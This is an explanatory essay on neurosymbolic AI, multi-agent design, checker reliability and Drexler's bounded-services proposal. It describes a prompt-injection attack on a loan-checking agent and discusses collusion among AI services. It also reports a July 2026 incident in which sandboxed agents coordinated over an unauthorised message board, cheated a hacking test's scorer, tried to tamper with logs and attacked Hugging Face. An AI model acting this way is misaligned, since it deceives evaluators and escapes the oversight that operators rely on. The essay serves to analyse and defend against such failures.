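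Guarantees are more reliable when the rule is a definition or a requirement. A network that fills in a form might give 31 February a 2% probability. A program can set that probability to zero and divide it among the valid dates, so the system can never output 31 February. Chiatti and colleagues describe similar methods that force a language model's output to follow a given grammar, such as that of a programming language.

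Belle and Marcus conclude that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for reliable AI but not sufficient. They argue that reliable answers about the world require a world model, an internal account of objects and how they behave, which neurosymbolic systems can provide. That doesn't rule out other ways of providing one. They also count a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, so someone could accept their conclusion and still expect most future progress to come from larger networks.

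### A network that feeds a logic program

The benefits depend heavily on how developers join the parts. In one common design, a network turns raw input into symbols and a logic program reasons about them. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, lets a network supply the probability that a statement is true. Its best-known test uses pairs of handwritten digits. The training data gives the sum of each pair but never says which digits the images show. The programmer supplies one rule:

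addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z equals N1 + N2. The network has to learn which digit each image shows.

Suppose the known sum is 8. The half-trained network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8. It gives the second image 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 0. Since it reads each image separately, the program multiplies the probabilities:

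| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Two of the four combinations give the right sum, so

P(sum is 8) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

loss = −ln 0.74 ≈ 0.30

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. Moving 0.01 of probability from "8" to "3" for the first image raises P from 0.74 to 0.748. The weights therefore shift towards reading the first image as a 3 and, by the same calculation, the second as a 5.

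Once the sum is known, the probability that the images are a 3 and a 5 is 0.72 divided by 0.74, or about 97%. The rule has therefore raised the network's confidence that the first image is a 3 from 80% to 97%. Training then uses the 97% as a label, even though no person labelled the image. If later training raises the probabilities of the two correct readings to 0.95 and 0.97, the loss falls to about 0.08.

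The network could still learn something wrong from a single pair, but many pairs together determine what each digit looks like. A sum of 0 is possible only if both images show 0. Once the network recognises zeros, a sum of 1 identifies the ones, and so on. This works only because the network is given the sums. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the network learns only that the digits in two images add up to the digit in a third. It can then satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0. Such a solution, which obeys the rules but gives the symbols the wrong meanings, is called a reasoning shortcut.

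### Rules as a training penalty

Developers can instead use a rule only during training, by adding a penalty whenever the network's output breaks it:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × rule penalty

The number λ sets how much the rule matters. Suppose a form has boxes for "employed" and "unemployed", and an applicant must tick exactly one. A network gives a probability of 0.7 that the first box has a tick and 0.6 that the second does. Treated as independent, these figures give

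P(exactly one tick) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

and a penalty of −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. If the network changes its estimates to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 would earn exactly the same penalty, so the network still needs labelled examples to learn which box has the tick.

This penalty is called semantic loss. Like DeepProbLog, it uses the negative logarithm of the probability that a logical statement holds. Logic Tensor Networks, a related method, use fuzzy logic, which treats values such as 0.7 and 0.6 as degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The choice affects what the network learns, because the two approaches can give the same statement different values. If A is 0.7 and B is 0.6, one version of fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the lower value, 0.6, whereas the probability of both is 0.42 if they are independent.

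The trained network runs as fast as any other because it no longer applies the rule, but for the same reason its outputs aren't guaranteed to follow it. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks may violate such rules after training, and Marra and colleagues explain that a penalty lets the network violate the rule if doing so improves its predictions. If the bank needs a firm limit, it has to check the rule on every application. Some developers instead build the constraint into the network's structure so that the network cannot produce a forbidden output, but each kind of constraint needs a suitable structure.

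### A language model that writes for a solver

A language model can write logic for a solver, much as it writes Python code for an interpreter in the Program-Aided Language approach. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal statements, or proves that none exist. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe systems that do this for several kinds of problem in a survey also called *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. For example, Logic-LM and LINC write logical formulas, while LLM+P writes planning problems in a formal language and passes them to an established planner.

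The translation is the weak point. Suppose a bank's policy says that only customers with a guarantor can get a loan. The correct translation is

Loan(x) → Guarantor(x)

which says that everyone who gets a loan has a guarantor. A model that reverses the arrow has written that everyone with a guarantor gets a loan. Told that Ana has a guarantor, the solver will then prove that she gets one. Each logical step is valid, but the conclusion does not follow from the bank's policy.

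LINC reduces such mistakes by having the model translate the question several times and taking the majority answer. Voting helps with random errors, but not if the model mistranslates the policy the same way each time. Delvecchio and colleagues identify translation errors as LINC's main weakness. A better language model should make fewer of them, so progress in scaling also improves this kind of neurosymbolic system.

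Developers can also use a solver during training. They have it solve thousands of problems, record the steps, and train a language model to imitate them. Yang and colleagues give LoGiPT as an example. The model may become better at logic, but it then reasons without the solver and can make mistakes that the solver would not.

### A network that guides a search

The kind of search that Newell and Simon described often has too many candidates to check. If there are 30 options at each of six steps, there are 30^6, or 729 million, possible paths. A neural network that picks the three most promising options at each step reduces this to 3^6, or 729.

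Broadly, AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search program to explore the positions that would follow. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to mathematics. Its network proposes steps in a proof, and Lean, a proof checker, accepts only valid ones.

This design makes good use of an unreliable network. A poor suggestion wastes time, but the checker still rejects any invalid proof. However, a network that leaves out the only path to a solution can make the search fail. The method also needs a test that is exact and takes little compute. The rules of Go and the proof checkers of mathematics provide one, but a bank cannot check on the day of the application whether a borrower will repay.

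### Who writes the rules, and what happens when they are wrong

Someone has to supply the rules, which takes one line for digit addition but took hours of work per rule for the engineering program SACON. The language of the rules also limits what people can express. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a system that turned a written request into logical constraints on a generated image. Its rules included no way to count, so it could not enforce a request for "a black dog and a white dog".

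Wrong rules do harm. Suppose the programmer writes subtraction instead of addition in the digit example. The only pair in which the first digit minus the second is 8 is 8 and 0, which has a probability of 0.02, so the loss rises to −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9. The rule implies with certainty that the images show an 8 and a 0, so training pushes the network away from its correct readings of 3 and 5. A network with ordinary labels would have done better without the rule.

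Marra and colleagues warn that rules that are too strict can make a system worse by forcing it to give answers that don't fit the data. A developer can enforce a doubtful rule with a mild penalty instead of a hard constraint, but then loses the guarantee that the system will follow it, which was a main reason for having the rule. Marra and colleagues consider the decision to use symbolic knowledge less important than which knowledge to encode and how strictly to enforce it.

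### Why exact inference is expensive

The digit example required adding up the probabilities of every combination that satisfied the rule, which computer scientists call weighted model counting. This was easy with four combinations, but a problem with 50 yes-or-no variables has 2^50, or about a quadrillion, and each new variable doubles the number.

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Even finding out whether such a puzzle has any solution can be very difficult. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. No one knows an algorithm that solves all cases of a #P-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

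That describes the worst case, and many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. For example, two ten-digit numbers have 10^20 possible combinations of digits, but a program that adds them column by column only has to store whether it is carrying a 1. Each column then involves at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, or 2,000 for all ten columns.

Developers often store such structure in an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that a program builds once and then reuses. The circuit for the digit example multiplies 0.8 by 0.9 and 0.2 by 0.1, then adds the results. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules the circuit becomes exponentially large.

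Neurosymbolic systems also run inefficiently on current hardware. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six of these systems and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took 35% to 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, a system for proving geometry theorems, these parts took 64% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic. Graphics processors are built for large, regular calculations, whereas logical reasoning involves many small, irregular ones. Ctrl-G, a text-editing system, needed more than five minutes for a single task on a desktop processor.

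Wan and colleagues designed a chip for this kind of reasoning and report that it ran 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and mobile graphics processors. That speed could make existing systems practical on a robot, but it does little about exponential growth. If each added yes-or-no variable doubles the work, a chip that is 50 times faster can handle only five or six more variables in the same time.

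### Approximate answers and three misconceptions

Systems can often avoid exact inference. An anytime method calculates limits on the answer and narrows them until time runs out. In the digit example, it might start with the pair 3 and 5, which satisfies the rule, so P is at least 0.72. Next it rejects 8 and 5, with a probability of 0.18, so P is at most 0.82. Rejecting 3 and 0 lowers the upper limit to 0.74. The method could stop there, with the limits of 0.72 and 0.74, without checking the last pair.

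Other methods estimate the total from a random sample of combinations, or train a second network to predict the result of the symbolic calculation. The second network is fast, but its errors are harder to bound, so a system that relies on it loses some of the certainty that symbolic inference was supposed to provide.

Marra and colleagues, who wrote their paper at a 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, consider it a misconception that neurosymbolic systems cannot scale. They cite a protein-design system that trained on samples of several thousand interacting amino acids. During training, the system predicted parts of each protein from the rest instead of calculating the probability of the whole protein. It then used an exact solver to produce designs. The example shows that a system can handle large problems even when inference is hard, though this one depended on finding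 an approximation that suited proteins.

They also deny that the symbolic part must be differentiable. This answers Yann LeCun's concern that a hard threshold, such as the bank's 40% limit, stops errors from flowing back to the network. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 that an applicant pays 1,350 a month and 0.4 that the applicant pays 1,150. The rule refuses the application at the first figure and approves it at the second, so the probability of a refusal is 0.6. That probability changes smoothly with the network's confidence, although the rule itself jumps at 40%. EM-NeSy, a training method, needs only the probability of each reading given the correct decision, and trains the network on those probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the network learns from a less accurate signal.

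Symbols can be statistically dependent, and the third misconception is that they cannot. The program in the digit example multiplied probabilities as if the two readings were independent, but that was a choice made for the example. DeepProbLog starts from independent events and can build dependent ones from them. If losing a job has a probability of 0.1 and always leads to both a missing salary and a missed payment, the two will occur together with a probability of 0.1. Treating them as independent would give only 0.01. Developers who ignore such links will get wrong probabilities, but this is an error in their model rather than a flaw in neurosymbolic methods generally.

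### Placing a system on the four RAIL dimensions

The label "neurosymbolic" covers very different designs, so Chiatti and colleagues, who include Garcez and Lamb, suggest describing a system on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). Reasoning ranges from patterns hidden in a network's weights to formal inference. Assurances range from testing a finished system to building in a guarantee. Interfacing covers how people and the system exchange knowledge, from a network's internal numbers to symbols with exact meanings. Learning covers how far the system relies on fixed knowledge, data or both, and whether what it learns can change its rules.

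The single model and the neurosymbolic version of the bank's loan system differ on all four:

| Dimension | Single model | Network and written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit in the weights | Implicit when reading documents, explicit when applying the limit |
| Assurances | Tests on past cases | Guaranteed refusal above 40%, given the extracted figures |
| Interfacing | Instructions and answers in ordinary language | Two figures and a rule that staff can read and edit |
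| Learning | From data | From data for the reader, with a fixed rule |

The scales make trade-offs easier to see. AlphaProof scores high on assurances because Lean checks its proofs. Mathematicians can also give it new lemmas (intermediate results) to use, but it cannot explain why it chose a particular step. Interfacing therefore needs at least two ratings, one for what people can tell the system and one for what they can learn from it.

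Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and that engineers would need formal definitions and measurements to use it in practice. For now, two engineers could place the same system at different points on the same scale. The scales also have no common unit, so a bank cannot use them to work out how much accuracy or speed to give up for a stronger guarantee.

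## The case for dividing the work among specialised agents

A developer can also divide a task among several decision-makers. The idea is older than language models. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child who stacks blocks relies on an agent called Builder. Builder calls on Add to put another block on the tower. Add then calls on Get, Put and Find, which can locate a block but contains no information about towers.

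Minsky wanted to explain how intelligence could come from parts that are not themselves intelligent. Today's agents differ from those parts because each usually runs on a language model that could attempt the whole task alone. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect several such agents to do better than one.

The modern argument comes from engineering. In the 2024 article *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley argued that developers were increasingly getting their best results by combining models with other components. For example, if a model solves a programming problem on 30% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then at least one of five attempts will be correct 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83% of the time. It might be very hard to train a model that does as well in one attempt. But this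 gain comes from repeated attempts and a reliable test, and it needs only one model, so the case for several agents has to rest on other advantages.

### What engineers gain from separate agents

One advantage is speed. Suppose extracting the figures from a loan application takes 4 minutes, checking for fraud takes 6 and deciding takes 2. A single agent that does these jobs in order takes 12 minutes. If two agents do the first two jobs at the same time, the applicant waits 8 minutes, though the bank still pays for 12 minutes of computing. No time is saved when each job depends on the result of the one before.

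Each agent also has its own context, which is the text it receives as input. Irrelevant text in the context can make a model's answers worse. The fraud agent may have to read 200 pages of bank statements, but the deciding agent needs only half a page of findings. However, the fraud agent may leave out the letter about a pay cut, which is the kind of information loss that supporters of end-to-end learning warn about.

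Limiting each agent's permissions is a stronger reason to divide the work. To look up an employer, the fraud agent has to open web pages, and a dishonest applicant could plant a sentence on one of them telling any AI reader to approve the loan. This attack, called prompt injection, is most dangerous if the agent that reads the page can also approve loans. If the fraud agent can only send a report, the attacker also has to get the instruction through the report. The bank can make that harder by having the fraud agent fill in a form with fixed fields, such as "deposits match pay slips: yes or no", instead of writing freely.

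Developers can replace one agent without rebuilding the rest. Two open protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different developers pass tasks to each other. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that neither protocol shows that an agent is competent or that a task marked "completed" was done correctly. The bank would have to test the whole team again after replacing an agent, because a new fraud agent may describe the same problem in words that the deciding agent misreads.

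Finally, a divided system can make errors easier to find. The bank can test the extraction agent on its own by giving it 1,000 pay slips with known figures and counting its mistakes. If the bank could only compare final decisions, it would not know whether a wrong approval came from a misread figure or from bad judgement. However, some errors arise in the messages between agents, and separate tests of each agent may miss them. Zhu and Cai warn that a team can obscure which component made an important choice, use more computing power and spread one model's error through several roles.

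Multi-agent systems are arguably most defensible when the parts really differ, for example in their permissions, models, sensors, owners or independently verifiable expertise. Naming three copies of one model "analyst", "critic" and "manager" creates no such difference. The copies may still explore more possibilities than one agent would, as may a panel of simulated doctors, but only experiments with equal computing budgets can show whether the extra agents help.

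### Small models for routine steps

Some agents with narrow jobs may not need a large model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper with contact addresses at the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that agents use only a small part of what a large model can do. An agent that turns requests into database queries doesn't need to write poetry, and it should always produce output in the same format. Developers can train a small model to do that in a few hours on graphics processors.

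The paper cites several small models that matched or beat much larger ones. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored as well as 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code generation, and ran about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. These results show that a model with 8 billion parameters can be good enough for a narrow job, and the argument for specialised agents depends only on that. The larger models are now old, so the results do not show that small models can keep up with the best current ones.

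According to the paper, running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. It also estimates how many calls to large models three open-source agents could hand to specialised small ones. The estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. If all calls to the large model cost the same and a small model costs one-twentieth as much, MetaGPT's remaining bill would be

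0.4 + 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.43

or 57% less than before. Open Operator would save 38% and Cradle about two-thirds. However, the percentages of replaceable calls are judgements based on descriptions of the agents. Nobody replaced the models and measured the results.

The paper also describes how to make the switch. Developers record the calls an agent makes, remove personal data, and group similar calls. They then train a small model for each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. The large model's answers can serve as the training examples. The small model is then partly a product of scaling, because it learns from a larger one.

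One of the two main objections the paper answers is that scaling laws suggest a large model will beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. The paper replies that those laws don't account for training on the specific task, and that a small model can reason for longer with the same compute. It adds that an agent system breaks hard problems into steps so simple that a large model's broader understanding is of little use. This last reply assumes that something in the system can break the problem up well, which may be the hardest part of the job. The paper allows for a large model as orchestrator. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also treats small models as the default, reserves large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and the synthesis of long texts.

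The other objection is that large providers have economies of scale, and the paper concedes that the matter is undecided. A provider can keep its servers busy with requests from thousands of customers. If the bank runs its own small model, it pays for the server even when no applications arrive. A cost advantage of 20 to 1 at full load disappears if the server is busy only 5% of the time. A company is therefore most likely to save money if it has a large and steady flow of similar requests.

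### The arithmetic of steps and checkers

Small errors accumulate over the steps of a task, as they do in a long chain of reasoning. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten succeed together with a probability of

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Dividing the task creates places to check the work. Suppose a checker examines the result of each step and catches and repairs 80% of the errors. Of the original 5%, only 5% × 0.2 = 1% remain. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds with a probability of

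0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The chain now fails on 10% of tasks instead of 40%. Few changes to a single step could reduce failures this much, which is why developers like to add reviewers and critics to their systems.

The calculation assumes that the checker is just as likely to catch one error as another. Now suppose that the checker and the worker share half of their mistakes, perhaps because both run on the same model. The checker never notices a shared mistake, but still repairs 80% of the others. The error that remains in each step is

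0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 5% × 0.2 = 3%

and the chain succeeds only 74% of the time. If they share all their mistakes, the checker adds cost and the success rate stays at 60%. A checker can also do harm by "repairing" results that were correct.

| Checker | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 99% | 90% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, but spoils 1% of correct results | 98% | 82% |
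| Shares half of the worker's mistakes | 97% | 74% |
| Shares all of the worker's mistakes | 95% | 60% |

To tell which row applies, a developer has to measure how often the checker catches the kinds of errors the worker actually makes. Reading the checker's comments is not enough, because a checker that shares the worker's mistake will confidently confirm it. Planting artificial errors in correct work may overstate the catch rate if those errors are more obvious than real ones.

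Zhu and Cai say that agents can make the same mistakes because they share training data, prompts, tools or sources, and that a critic that sees the same misleading context as the worker is not an external verifier. If the extraction agent misreads a payment of 1,350 as 1,150 and the checker sees only the extracted figures, even a perfect checker will approve the application. A checker that adds up the payments in the bank statements has a good chance of finding the mistake, even if it runs on the same model as the extraction agent. A program that runs tests on code is more independent because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, but it can detect only the faults that the tests cover.

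The same reasoning applies when two agents must both approve an action. If each wrongly approves 5% of bad loans, both will approve only 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if they always make the same mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint, borrows this arrangement from gene networks, where some genes switch on only when two signals are present, and derives limits on its errors that account for correlation. Its main practical lesson is that the value of a second approval depends on how often the two agents make the same mistakes.

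Correlation between steps has the opposite effect from correlation between worker and checker. If all the errors fall on the same 5% of difficult applications, the ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, even though each step is no more reliable. The 60% estimate therefore applies to independent errors. Real chains can also do worse than 60%, because a small error in one step may make the next step harder.

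Handing work over can introduce errors too. If ten agents do the ten steps and each of the nine handovers garbles something important 1% of the time, the success rate falls from 90% to about 83%. A single agent that checked its own work at every step would avoid these handovers but be more likely to miss its own mistakes. Using small models involves a similar trade-off. If the bank uses them for six of the ten steps and they succeed 98% of the time instead of 99%, the chain's success rate drops from 90% to 85%. Whether that is worth the saving depends on what a failed application costs the bank.

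### Drexler's bounded services

Some writers see division of labour as a route to safety. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a single system that is more capable than people and pursues its own goal far into the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of such goals would lead a system to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, because all of these would help it succeed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Drexler (2019) replied that highly capable AI need not be a single system with a long-term goal of its own.

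Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of systems that together could do any task, including developing new systems. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. In Drexler's example, a translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its goal is only to translate the text it is given. Greater intelligence would improve the translation without giving the service any reason to plan for next year. Such planning would waste resources, so developers who want an efficient service have reason to train it out.

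Drexler also separated developing a system from using it. In his model, a development service produces a new version of, for example, a translation service, and people and other services test it. The finished version then stays fixed until the next release. Developers can test a fixed system far more thoroughly than one that keeps changing.

Drexler applied this to an example from the safety literature, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and it steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. He pointed out that medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money, and that a separate service could do each one. People would still approve spending and clinical trials, as the law already requires, and no service would have "cure cancer" as its own goal.

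Drexler doubted that many services working together amount to one large agent, because there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, and because agents can compete or criticise each other's work. A user can also choose to consult an agent or its rival, which would be impossible if the two were really one agent.

Drexler accepted that services might collude to deceive people, but thought that designers could make this difficult. Collusion is easier among a few similar agents that meet repeatedly, can observe one another's actions and can succeed even if some of them don't cooperate. Designers can instead use many different systems with different information and conflicting objectives, and start each task with a copy that has no memory of earlier tasks. Suppose five critics examine a deceptive plan that any one of them can expose. If each independently stays silent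 half of the time, all five stay silent about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If they all reason alike, the figure could be as high as 50%. Drexler's safeguard is therefore weaker when the critics reason alike, as is the checker in the ten-step chain.

This weakness has become more important as AI has developed. Drexler expected efficient systems to lack abilities that their task did not require, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. Today one language model can do both, because training one broad model and reusing it is often cheaper than training a specialist for each task. Drexler's central argument does not depend on narrow knowledge, since he allowed services to know almost anything and limited their tasks, time and resources instead. But services that share one set of weights are very similar, and he listed similarity among the conditions that make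 collusion easier.

### Whether competition favours agents over tools

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would work against limits on what AI systems may do. A tool, in his sense, gives a person information or advice and leaves the action to them, while an agent acts by itself. Branwen argued that agents would win because people are slow and expensive. For example, a bank that needs a loan officer to approve every application will lose customers to a rival that answers in a minute.

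His other reason was that a system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how much computation to spend on a problem. It will therefore tend to become more capable than a system that only learns from the data people give it. On this view, agents will be better even at the work that people wanted tools for.

Part of this argument does not affect Drexler's position, because the services he describes include agents that act on their own within a bounded task. He agreed that competition would push people to hand over decisions where speed matters, such as in missile defence and financial trading. He thought strategic decisions were different because they usually allow time for thought. If a system can make an excellent decision, it can also offer several excellent options, and leaders have good reason to make the choice themselves.

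Drexler also answered the point about learning, using self-driving cars as an example. The cars can collect experience on the road while a central developer uses it to train, test and release a new version for all of them. With a million cars, the developer gathers experience a million times faster than any single car could. The cars benefit from learning by acting, although no car changes its own goals or abilities while driving.

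Companies now sell agents that browse the web and write software, which bears out much of what Branwen expected. But most of this work still fits Drexler's description of a service. A coding agent typically receives a defined task, works on it in an isolated environment and returns the result for review. Zhu and Cai found much stronger public evidence that agents can complete such bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

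The harder problem for Drexler is that many small decisions can add up to a strategic one. A bank may let a system decide individual loans because customers want quick answers. It may then let the system adjust the 40% limit each week because a committee would respond to the economy more slowly. The bank has a competitive reason for each step, but after a few years the system is setting its lending policy without the directors ever having chosen to give that up.

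Some people will also want an agent without limits. Drexler argued that such agents offer society no compelling value because services could do the same useful work. That gives little reason for restraint to someone who wants a system to earn as much money as possible by any means. Drexler recognised this problem. He wrote that agents built to maximise money would pose particularly difficult problems, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. His argument is therefore stronger as advice about what to build than as a forecast of what people will build.

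### When a collection of services behaves like an agent

Besides competition, Drexler's position faces the threat that bounded services can form an unbounded system, by accident or design. Suppose a bank instructs an orchestrator to increase its lending over the next five years. The orchestrator keeps a record of what has worked and calls on services for advertising, pricing and approval. Each call ends within minutes, so anyone who inspected only the separate services would miss that the whole system pursues a goal for five years.

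The same thing can happen without an orchestrator. If the bank trains the advertising service and the pricing service separately on profit, the first may learn to find people who are desperate for money, and the second may learn to charge them as much as they will pay. Together they drive customers into debt without either service planning it.

Drexler conceded that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for more research on how agent-like behaviour can arise from services. But he denied that every system that behaves this way has a will. A market economy as a whole tends to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its technology, though no mind intends this. He called such tendencies tropisms, the word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. The distinction matters much less to the customers in debt, who are harmed either way, than it does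 for control. A planner might anticipate an attempt to correct it and act to prevent it, whereas the bank can end a harmful drift by retraining the pricing service.

His practical reply is to limit the coordination too. People would choose the goals, and the orchestrator would carry out a task such as "propose next month's advertising budget" and then stop. Competing services would criticise its proposal. This shows that a company could build a broadly capable system without a long-range planner at its centre, but companies may not accept the inconvenience, since an orchestrator that remembers last year's results is more useful than one that starts afresh each month.

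Zhu and Cai distinguish between memory, learned skills and permission to act, each of which can last beyond a single task. They see lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory. The bank could let its orchestrator keep its records but make its authority to spend expire every month unless a person renewed it. The orchestrator would keep most of its usefulness, and the bank would have a regular opportunity to stop it.

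### The July 2026 agent incident

All of these safeguards assume that the parts are separate. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents showed how that assumption can fail. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. The three investigators concluded that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

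Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, put the number of agents at about 1,200. Each was in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

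The incident shows that running agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee that they work independently. The agents found a way to communicate, and one agent's discovery could then help hundreds of others. If 900 of 1,200 agents reach the same answer independently, their agreement is evidence for that answer, but it is weaker evidence if they can exchange messages, because all 900 may have copied one answer.

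Large numbers did not prevent coordination either, although Drexler listed them among the things that make collusion harder. He also listed another condition, that collusion fails unless everyone takes part. That condition was not met here, because an agent could not stop the attack just by ignoring the message board.

However, the incident does not test Drexler's design. He proposed different systems with limited tasks and conflicting objectives, including critics to expose errors. The agents in the July incident were all taking the same test, so a cheat found by one could benefit all of them, and they could build on each other's work for days. A fair test would need critics that gain by reporting a cheat, and fresh copies that cannot read what earlier ones wrote. Someone would also need to check directly that the agents are separated, for example by placing a unique phrase in one sandbox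 and searching for it in all the others.

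## Do strong models still gain from symbolic parts?

A symbolic part of an AI system can produce training data or rewards, help find an answer, or check an answer afterwards. It may be valuable in one of these roles and useless in another. For example, a proof checker could be essential for verifying the million proofs a model learns from, but unnecessary once the model has learned to write good proofs.

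The best evidence comes from mathematics, because developers there have used symbolic parts in all three roles and have also built systems that answer without them.

### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its symbolic engine, DDAR, starts from the facts in the problem and applies geometric rules and algebra until nothing new follows. For example, it derives from AB = AC that the angles at B and C are equal. Many proofs also need a point that isn't in the problem, such as the midpoint of a side, and the rules can't be used to choose it. A language model therefore proposes a point, the engine derives everything new that follows, and the cycle repeats until the engine reaches the goal or runs out of time.

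No large collection of such proofs existed, so the developers used the engine to make one. A program drew random figures, and the engine derived what it could and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If the proof used a point that the conclusion didn't mention, that point became a training example of a useful addition. Besides producing the training data, the engine does the deduction and guarantees that each step of a finished proof follows from a rule.

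Trinh and colleagues, who built AlphaGeometry, reported in 2024 that it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while its symbolic engine alone solved 14. *Newclid* (2024) presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry. Its developers worked mainly on the engine because they considered it more important to the final result than the language model. They also noted that AlphaGeometry does better on olympiad problems than on plane geometry in general.

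AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor, as Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Much of the gain probably came from a better formal language, which can express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The old system solved 54/66, or about 82%, of the problems it could express. If the newly expressible problems were about as hard as the others, the wider language alone would have raised the total to about 72%, which accounts for 18 of the 30 points gained. The rest came from improvements to the language model, the engine and the search. However good its search, the system cannot solve the 12% of problems that its language cannot express.

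### AlphaProof and the olympiad results

AlphaProof works on other kinds of mathematics and writes its proofs in Lean. Its developers first used a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, which produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts that Lean accepted. Bad translations did little harm, because even an unintended statement can be good practice. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before answering, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

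Lean supplied the rewards in training. During a search, it shows what remains to be proved after each step, and at the end it accepts or rejects the whole proof.

Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* gives their score as 28 of 42 points. A gold medal required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

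In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general language model had scored 35 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Both models solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

The 2025 results show that a strong model can reach gold without a symbolic part to help it find or check its answers. Symbolic parts may still have helped in training, because both companies used reinforcement learning and neither has published enough about it to rule out rewards from a program such as Lean. The results also aren't a controlled comparison with the previous year's, because the problems differed and the general models were a year newer.

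### Research mathematics and the value of a checker

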